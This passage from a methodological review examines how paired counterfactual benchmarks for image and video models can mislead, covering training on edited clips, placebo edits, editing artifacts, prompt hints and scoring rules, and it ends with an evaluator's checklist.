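The next table compares three versions of a model with about 2 billion parameters. The held-out clips include new speed ratios, video collections and combinations of changes, but their questions come from the same software.

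| Training data | Average of 12 benchmark scores | Held-out transformed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions and questions | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| With "forward or in reverse?" questions added | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| With all 14 kinds of transformation added | 66.0% | 95.0% |

The second version learned its extra task, correctly judging the direction of 95.9% of new clips, but barely improved elsewhere. BioReason likewise learned its extra task, naming changed DNA letters, but this barely increased its use of DNA to name diseases.

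### Does each original need a matching edit?

Huang and colleagues compared training on real videos, edited videos and both. Without any of this training, the model's pair accuracy was 52.8%. It fell to 29.0% with training on real videos alone and to 13.1% with edited videos alone, but rose to 70.6% with both. Training on edited videos alone probably replaced the model's existing prior with an expectation that every video would show something odd.

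A mixture of unrelated real and edited videos might have worked as well as matched pairs. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this by using random partners from the same category of event. Matched partners did better by 2.9 points, a difference of only five of the 168 test pairs.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger comparison between two training sets, each with 217,000 questions about transformed clips. One set used each scene at most once, while the other kept paired questions together. The model trained with pairs answered both questions correctly for 96.7% of pairs with new speed ratios, compared with 84.4% for the other model, and its benchmark average was 1.3 points higher. Both models averaged 92.1% on single questions about held-out clips.

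This suggests that partners make answers more consistent. But the speed questions had no partners in either version, so the model can't have learned this consistency directly from speed pairs. Balanced answers seem to provide most of the benefit, and exact matching may add some.

### Do the gains carry over to new kinds of edit?

For impossible events in PriorPair, the question is whether the video is physically valid, and for unexpected outcomes, it is whether the expected event happened. Zhao and colleagues trained on each kind of event separately and on both together. The table gives pair accuracy.

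| Training pairs | Impossible events (127 pairs) | Unexpected outcomes (41 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 36.6% |
| Impossible events only | 26.0% | 29.3% |
| Unexpected outcomes only | 1.6% | 63.4% |
| Both | 40.9% | 61.0% |

Training on one kind of pair didn't help with the other. Scores fell by three to five pairs, which is weak evidence of harm. The two kinds also used different questions, which may have made it harder for the model to transfer what it had learned. Training on both kinds together did help with impossible events.

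Zhao and colleagues also used IntPhys2, an outside benchmark of possible and impossible events in computer-generated scenes. Before training, InternVL2.5-8B judged 93.5% of the possible events correctly but only 6.9% of the impossible ones. Afterwards, the figures were 45.5% and 56.7%. Zhao and colleagues accurately describe this as a reduction in bias that generalizes. The model no longer judged nearly every event possible, but it hadn't learned to tell possible events from impossible ones, as overall accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%.

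Training on the transformed clips gave better results within a single skill. In one test, Kim and colleagues made the motion speed up or slow down halfway through a video by filling one half with a short central part of a clip and the other half with the whole clip. The model had practised the same question on other clips, but no training example changed speed in this way. Pair accuracy was 87.8% with the transformed clips in training and 6.7% without them. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

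The improvement was much smaller on questions that other researchers wrote. Kim and colleagues reversed videos from five existing benchmarks, using questions whose options already included the answer for the reversed video. After 8,000 training steps, the model trained with transformed clips solved 36.8% of these pairs, compared with 32.3% for the model trained without them. It gave the same answer to both versions 32.7% of the time, down from 40.1%. A word-swapping rule chose the new answers, so some may be wrong, but the model hadn't learned to handle reversal in general.

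### Ordinary benchmarks

Training on pairs mostly left general video skills intact, and sometimes improved them. After both training stages, the DualityVidQA model gained between 1.2 and 5.8 points on four general benchmarks. Pairing doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the comparison of training data, edited videos alone raised the average on these benchmarks by 1.7 points, almost as much as real and edited videos together (1.8).

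For PriorPair, scores on Video-MME hardly changed. InternVL2.5-8B went from 61.4% to 61.9%, and VideoLLaMA3-7B, which Zhao and colleagues trained in the same way, went from 60.3% to 60.2%.

The 4.5-point average gain from the transformed clips is larger, but three of the 12 scores account for about 84% of it. The score for matching videos to captions in Vinoground, itself a paired benchmark, rose by 24.8 points. Scores on TOMATO and TempCompass, which test understanding of motion and time, rose by 13.4 and 7.0 points. Five other scores changed by no more than a point.

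The model's scores improved most on speed questions, by 62.9 points on TOMATO and 21.8 points on TempCompass. Other researchers built these questions, so the model had learned more than the format of its training examples. It had learned to use speed, which the training required, while its general knowledge scores stayed the same.

### Rewarding dependence on the deciding region

Zhu and colleagues tried to encourage a model to use the picture without training it on pairs. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 10,000 examples from REF-L4, a dataset that marks the relevant object in each picture with a box. For each answer, they measured how much the model's word probabilities changed when noise partly covered the box. Among eight answers to the same question, the one with the largest change gained 0.10 in reward and the one with the smallest change lost 0.10. The adjustment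 was too small to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

On VisualFLIP, the model's pair accuracy was 8.5% before training, 12.2% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 13.7% with the bonus, averaged equally over the four kinds of edit. The collapse rate fell from 48.8% to 44.1% without the bonus and to 42.6% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

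The bonus didn't help with changes to rules, where pair accuracy was 14.4% with the bonus and 15.4% without it. A box around one object may miss the evidence when the answer depends on a rule that connects several objects. Zhu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. They ran it once, on one model, so the small differences may be due to chance.

### Reading a pair score after training

The limit on blind models still holds after training on pairs, but a model that sees the input can learn what a benchmark's edits usually look like. In PriorPair's questions about physical validity, the correct answer is "valid" for the original and "invalid" for the edited version, so a model could solve pairs by recognizing signs of editing, without understanding the events.

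Comparisons between models also become harder to interpret. Before training on DualityVidQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trailed GPT-4o by 13 points on the held-out pairs, and afterwards it led by 11. On TOMATO, it trailed by 11 points before training and by 5 afterwards. Someone who saw only the paired scores could conclude that the small model had become better at using video in general.

Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model has trained on pairs from the same source or with the same kinds of edit. Keeping individual test pairs out of training isn't enough, as the PriorPair results show. A stronger test uses kinds of edit that weren't in the training pairs. If the training edits add wings to birds, the test could remove wheels from cars or change the order of events in a video. The test should also include unedited inputs from outside the training collection, to detect whether the model has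 merely learned to expect unusual inputs.

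## What can make a paired result misleading?

Paired results can mislead even when a model hasn't trained on similar pairs. The model may change its answer without using the deciding detail, or answer wrongly for some reason other than following its prior.

### Reactions to irrelevant edits

A model may say that a bird has two wings, then give a different answer when the input is edited to add a third. The added wing may not be the reason, because models also change their answers after edits that have nothing to do with the question.

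In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. When they swapped the gender, the model changed 14.9% of its answers, which looks like gender bias. They then tried a placebo edit, leaving the gender alone and rewording one sentence to change about the same share of the text. This should not have changed any answers, but it changed 14.1% of them. The gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

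A version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a gap that is less likely to be chance (p = 0.038). Only the large model, then, shows any evidence of reacting to gender specifically. Without the placebo edits for comparison, the small model would seem twice as sensitive to gender as the large one.

The comparison works question by question:

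excess change = change after the targeted edit − change after the placebo edit

The researchers then test whether the average excess is above zero. They can count a change only when the model gives a different answer, but comparing its probabilities for all the options is a finer measure. This comparison also picks up changes that leave the answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

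Yang and colleagues used this test to re-examine MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study of the dataset had concluded that changes to gender and writing style influence language models more than they do human experts. The re-analysis covered four kinds of edit (swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain wording and adding colorful wording), three yes/no questions about care, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change. Of the 120 tests, only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than rewording, after correction for the number of tests. All five involved colorful wording and the smaller model.

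Null results here are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. Three of the five measures, which account for 72 of the 120 tests, use only the final yes or no, and they rarely detected moderate effects in the researchers' own simulations. With only 100 descriptions, the other tests could also miss small effects. Yang and colleagues therefore say that a null result means the effect is indistinguishable from that of rewording, and may not mean there is no effect.

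The test detects strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, compared with about 3% and 0% after rewording. This is effectively a paired what-if question, because the swap changes the correct answer.

#### Choosing a placebo edit

A placebo edit should be about as large as the edit it is compared with. On one of the MedPerturb questions, the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers when 5% of the text was reworded, and 14% when 60% was reworded. Uncertain and colorful wording seemed to have large effects when the researchers compared it with a much smaller placebo, one irrelevant sentence added to the start. This was probably in part because those edits changed far more of the text.

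Running the unedited prompt several times can't replace a comparison with a reworded prompt, because it measures how much the answers vary at random, not how the model reacts to a harmless change. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effect of rewording.

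For pictures, the placebo can be a copy made by the image editor with no change requested. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses the editor Qwen-Image-Edit to reproduce a picture without changing its content, then marks where the copy differs from the original. Evaluators can give a model both the original and the copy and count how often its answer changes.

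#### Why the new answer matters

In the gender test, any changed answer counts as a reaction. A paired what-if question requires more, because the model has to reach one particular new answer. Suppose a model answers a share a of the originals correctly, changes its answer after a share r of all edits, relevant or not, and picks the new answer evenly from the other options. With k options, this alone solves

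a × r ÷ (k − 1)

of the pairs. If a is 90% and r is 14.1%, that is 12.7% of pairs with two options but only 4.2% with four. A switch to the new gold answer is therefore stronger evidence than a switch alone, and the advantage grows with the number of options. On a yes/no question it disappears, because every switch away from a correct answer lands on the new gold answer.

Placebo edits therefore matter most for yes/no questions and for models that change their answers easily. In the VisualFLIP tests, GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40% of the placebo edits. If it changed its answers as often on yes/no pairs, it could solve more than a third of them without using the deciding detail.

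### Traces of editing

A model can also reach the right new answer by recognizing how the designers made the wrong option or the edited version. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks in which the model sees one picture with two captions and must choose the true one.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier benchmarks of this kind had used simple rules, such as swapping two words, to produce the false captions. Some of these captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse", could be rejected without seeing the picture. To measure the problem, they used two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. Each chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a picture and a caption match.

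They then built a benchmark of 7,512 items in three steps. First, ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible false captions. Second, people removed any that were true of the picture. Third, the researchers compared the true and false captions' scores for plausibility and grammar. They kept equal numbers of items in which the true caption led by certain amounts and items in which the false caption led by about the same amounts. The two blind models then scored 49 to 50%, the same as guessing.

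Balancing also made a training method look less effective. Researchers had fine-tuned CLIP to tell true captions from false ones made by replacing a word. On false captions made by the old rules, this training raised accuracy to 94.5%, from 77.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, close to the human score of 95.3%. On the new benchmark's word-replacement captions, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the apparent gain probably came from learning to recognize badly made captions.

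#### Balancing against two models was not enough

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and found that other blind models could still solve much of one of them, SugarCrepe. The table shows accuracy on false captions that add an object, and the average over all seven types.

| Model | Sees the picture | Added object | Average |
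|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used for the balancing | No | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Closely related text model | No | 96.6% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| Caption model fine-tuned on COCO | No | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| CLIP | Yes | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Llama 2's score partly reflects caption length. The model chose the caption with the higher total probability, and a longer sentence usually has a lower one, so adding "and a trash can" to a false caption usually makes it less likely to be chosen. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, later found that always choosing the shorter caption was correct for 98.8% of 1,000 such items. The caption model had another advantage because it was fine-tuned on captions from COCO, the collection that supplied SugarCrepe's true captions. It could therefore favor the style of the people who wrote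 those captions over ChatGPT's.

So balancing, like deleting questions, removes the clues that the chosen models use but can leave others. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same kind of source, offering several of each, and scoring several pictures and captions together. If a second picture makes the "false" caption true, a model that always picks the shorter caption gets one of the two pictures wrong.

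#### When the traces are in the picture

Adding a second picture moves the problem from the text to the images. Udandarao and colleagues warn that generated pictures are easy to tell from real photographs, so a model could recognize the edited versions by appearance alone.

One remedy is to pass the originals through the generator as well. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes doing this with Gemini, which is instructed to reproduce the scene while preserving the object, the detail that decides the answer, the background, the lighting and the camera angle. Both versions then share the generator's overall look, but a local flaw, such as a smudge where the third wing joins the body, would remain.

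Another remedy is to measure where the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses software to outline the object that should change and align the two pictures, because generators often shift or stretch a scene slightly. The software then calculates the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if enough changed inside and little changed outside. DiffSpot's stricter rule, which allows no changed pixels elsewhere, suits web pages that a program renders, but many acceptable edits to photographs would fail it.

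This check can't show whether the model uses a flaw inside the outline. A designer could look for such flaws by training a simple classifier to separate originals from edited versions, then testing it on placebo edits to the same object. If it labels the placebos as edited too, it is probably detecting traces left by the editing, and the tested model might also detect them.

### Wrong answers with other causes

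If a model answers "two" for the bird with three wings, the answer matches the prior, but the model may have missed the third wing. Or it may have detected the wing and avoided an answer that sounds false. With less familiar subjects, a model can answer correctly because it hasn't learned what is usual and so has no prior to overcome.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, try to separate these causes with four tests on the same subject. The benchmark has 302 subjects and 2,576 pictures. For the Statue of Liberty, the edited picture shows it holding a sword instead of a torch, and the tests are:

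1. Knowledge. With an ordinary picture of the statue, the model judges from common sense whether it holds a torch and whether it holds a sword.
2. Perception. With the edited picture, the model judges whether the statue is present and whether an umbrella is.
3. Willingness. The model gets the edited picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, then judges the torch and sword statements by that sentence.
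4. Reliance on the prior. The model judges the same two statements from the edited picture alone.

To pass a test, the model must judge both statements correctly. The third test includes only items that passed the first, and the fourth includes only those that passed all the others. The next table gives the share of eligible items that passed each test. Its last column shows the fourth test's result without this filtering.

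| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Willingness | Picture alone, filtered | Picture alone, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 80.5% | 90.4% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-NEXT 72B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

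LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP look equally poor on the unfiltered test, at about 21%. When the items they failed for other reasons are removed, LLaVA-1.5 passes nearly three times as often as InstructBLIP. Gemini Pro Vision's failure rate drops from 34.5% to 21%, so many of its failures were on items where it had already failed a simpler test.

InstructBLIP did worse on the filtered items, where it had passed the first three tests, than on all items. It must therefore have passed the fourth test more often on items where it had failed an earlier one. This suggests that some of its passes were luck, since guessing on two true/false statements succeeds 25% of the time. The filtered scores also aren't a fair comparison between models, because they cover different items for each one. At most about 25% of the items passed the filter for LLaVA-1.5, and about 17% for InstructBLIP.

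The perception test asks about the statue rather than the sword, so a model can pass it without being able to see what the statue is holding. If that model then failed the last test, it would appear to be relying on the prior, even if it failed because it couldn't see the object. A better test would ask about the deciding detail, for example by showing only the hand and asking what it holds.

The last test also uses only edited pictures, without their unedited partners, and with a prompt to forget common sense. A blind model that took this as a cue to always give the answer contrary to common sense would pass every time. The knowledge test doesn't prevent this, because its prompt calls for common sense. Using the fourth prompt with the ordinary picture too, and requiring correct answers for both, would remove this shortcut.

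The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The staged design is still useful because a single accuracy figure can't show whether a model needs more knowledge, better vision or less reliance on its prior.

### Hints in the question and options

The question "How many wings does this bird have?" draws the model's attention to the wings, and the answer option "three" hints that three is possible. A person who uploads the photograph and asks for a description gives neither hint. A model can therefore do well on paired questions and still miss the same details when the prompt doesn't point to them.

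Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, measured how much these hints help on the 600 test pairs of DualityVidQA, whose edited videos show abnormal events. They gave each model the question with its options, then the question alone, then only a general instruction to describe the video, each in a fresh conversation. They scored the multiple-choice answers by exact match and used a language model or similar verifier to judge whether the other responses captured the event. The table gives pair accuracy.

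| Model | Question and options | Question only | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 84.0% | 40.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8% | 14.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on DualityVidQA | 76.8% | 46.2% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.3% | 27.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with FADE | 84.6% | 76.5% | 57.0% |

GPT-5.6's score fell by more than half without the answer options. The whole loss came from the edited videos, where its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 40.7% and then to 25.8%. Its accuracy on the real videos rose slightly, from 96.8% to 99.0%. It can often confirm an abnormal event when an option describes it, but it reports far fewer of these events when no option mentions them.

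Some of this drop has other causes. Answer options allow lucky guesses, although random choice solves only 4.5% of these pairs. A description can also leave out an event that the model detected, and the verifier's standards affect the scores for open answers. Zhao and colleagues treat the gaps between formats as diagnostic rather than as strict causal effects.

The training on DualityVidQA pairs described earlier used multiple-choice questions, but it also helped when the model had no answer options to choose from. It added 31 points when the model was asked the question without them and 16 points when it was asked for a description. The trained model still described the event correctly in only about a quarter of the pairs.

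FADE is a training method aimed at this gap. It first teaches a model to connect its answers to the part of the video where the abnormal event occurs. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, removing first the answer options and later the question. The reward also requires the model to judge the real partner video correctly, so it can't succeed by reporting something abnormal every time. The full method reached 76.5% with the question alone and 57.0% in descriptions. Training on all three formats at once, instead of removing the hints step by step, gave 67.8% and 48.8%.

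The FADE model was trained on edits from the same source as the test, so part of its lead over GPT-5.6 comes from practice with such videos. It also led on IPV-Bench, a separate collection of impossible videos, where it described 60.2% of the events correctly, compared with 25.5% for GPT-5.6. IPV-Bench has no ordinary videos, so it can't be used alone to measure false alarms. But the model described 99.8% of DualityVidQA's real videos correctly, which suggests that it rarely invented abnormal events.

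Hints in the answer options do no harm if the test is meant to check whether a model can use a detail when asked about it. But if the model will have to detect problems by itself, for example in security footage, its score with those options will greatly overstate how well it does.

### Does strict scoring hide ability?

The problems described so far mostly make models look better than they are, or make their errors hard to explain. Some researchers argue that scoring pairs strictly can also make models look worse than they are. The dispute is about Winoground, a benchmark of 400 groups, each with two pictures and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people".

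Models such as CLIP give every combination of picture and caption a matching score. The strict rule, called the group score, requires each picture to score higher with its own caption than with the other one, and each caption to score higher with its own picture. Here is an invented example:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Picture 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. But picture 1 scores higher than picture 2 with both captions, including caption 2 (0.32 versus 0.29), so the group fails.

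*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes a looser rule that compares the total scores of the two possible matchings. In the example, the correct matching totals 0.34 + 0.29 = 0.63 and the wrong one totals 0.32 + 0.27 = 0.59, so the group passes. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score on Winoground rises from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human estimate of 85.5%. SigLIP-B16, a small model similar to CLIP, rises from 10.25% to 67%.

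They also show that a model can carry this gain over to the strict rule by picking the more likely matching for each group, then training on its own choices until its scores satisfy all four comparisons. This method uses no gold answers, but it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two pictures.

Anudeep and Poddar look for the cause of the failures. CLIP represents each picture and each caption as a list of numbers, and the matching score measures how closely a picture's list agrees with a caption's list. The two captions share most of their content, and one picture may fit that shared content better than the other does. The researchers remove the part of each picture's list that agrees with the average of the two captions.

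After this correction, a picture's scores for the two captions are equal in size and opposite in sign. If each picture scores higher with its own caption, picture 1 scores +x with caption 1 and −x with caption 2, while picture 2 scores −y with caption 1 and +y with caption 2. Caption 1 then scores higher with picture 1, because +x is greater than −y, and caption 2 scores higher with picture 2, because +y is greater than −x. The correction never changes which caption scores higher for a picture, so a group passes exactly when both pictures scored higher with their own captions before the correction.

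On five versions of CLIP and SigLIP, this correction raised the group score by 21 to 27 points. For the most common version, CLIP ViT-B/32, it rose from 9% to 31%. In about 60% of the groups where a caption had scored higher with the wrong picture, the model had already given the correct matching the higher total score. The remaining 69% of groups still fail after the correction because at least one picture scores higher with the wrong caption.

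#### Strictness is what blocks guessing

Each change of rule also makes it easier to pass by guessing. If all four scores in a group are random, 1 group in 6 passes the strict rule. With the correction, 1 in 4 passes, because each of the two pictures has an even chance of scoring higher with the right caption. Half pass the looser rule, because it compares only two possible matchings.

| Scoring rule | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-B16 | GPT-4.1 |
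|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict group score | 16.7% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 69.8% |
| After removing shared caption content | 25.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% | – |
| Better total matching | 50.0% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 91.4% |

The gain of 21 to 27 points therefore raises the five small models from below chance to slightly above it, with corrected scores of 28% to 37%. With 400 groups, guessing would usually score between 21% and 29%, so the weakest model isn't clearly better than guessing.

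For GPT-4.1, more of the gain remains after chance is subtracted. It scores 64% of the possible range above chance under the strict rule and 83% under the looser one, so the strict rule did understate its ability somewhat. But the human estimate of 85.5% comes from the strict rule, so it can't be fairly compared with a score for which chance is 50%.

The looser rule also gives the model information that it wouldn't normally have. Someone who shows a model one photograph doesn't provide a second one and a guarantee that each fits a different caption. For the bird, suppose a model gives "three" a probability of 10% for the original and 20% for the edited version. Comparing the two would show that the third wing had some effect, even though the model would still answer "two" both times.

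This defect of the group score doesn't affect pair accuracy in the separate format, where the model only chooses between answers for one picture at a time. That choice corresponds to the part of the group score that the correction leaves unchanged, which is whether the model scores the right caption higher for each picture. Pair accuracy can still miss partial sensitivity, as in the example with 10% and 20%. To detect it, an evaluator can also report the change in probabilities as a separate measure with its own chance level.

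### A checklist for building or reading a paired test

- Run the models without the input, with the same prompt, and state the chance level for the exact scoring rule.
- Include placebo edits of about the same size as the deciding edits, and report how often answers change after each.
- Require the specific new gold answer, preferably with more than two options.
- Process originals and edited versions with the same tools, and check that little changed outside the intended area.
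- Try simple rules, such as choosing the shorter option or the picture that looks edited.
- Test separately whether the model can see the deciding detail and knows what is usual.
- In side-by-side tests, include pairs with no difference.
- If the model will have to notice details unprompted, repeat the test without options and then without the question.
- Report the number of pairs, the uncertainty, and whether the designers chose items that particular models had failed.
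- Find out whether the model has trained on the same kinds of edit.
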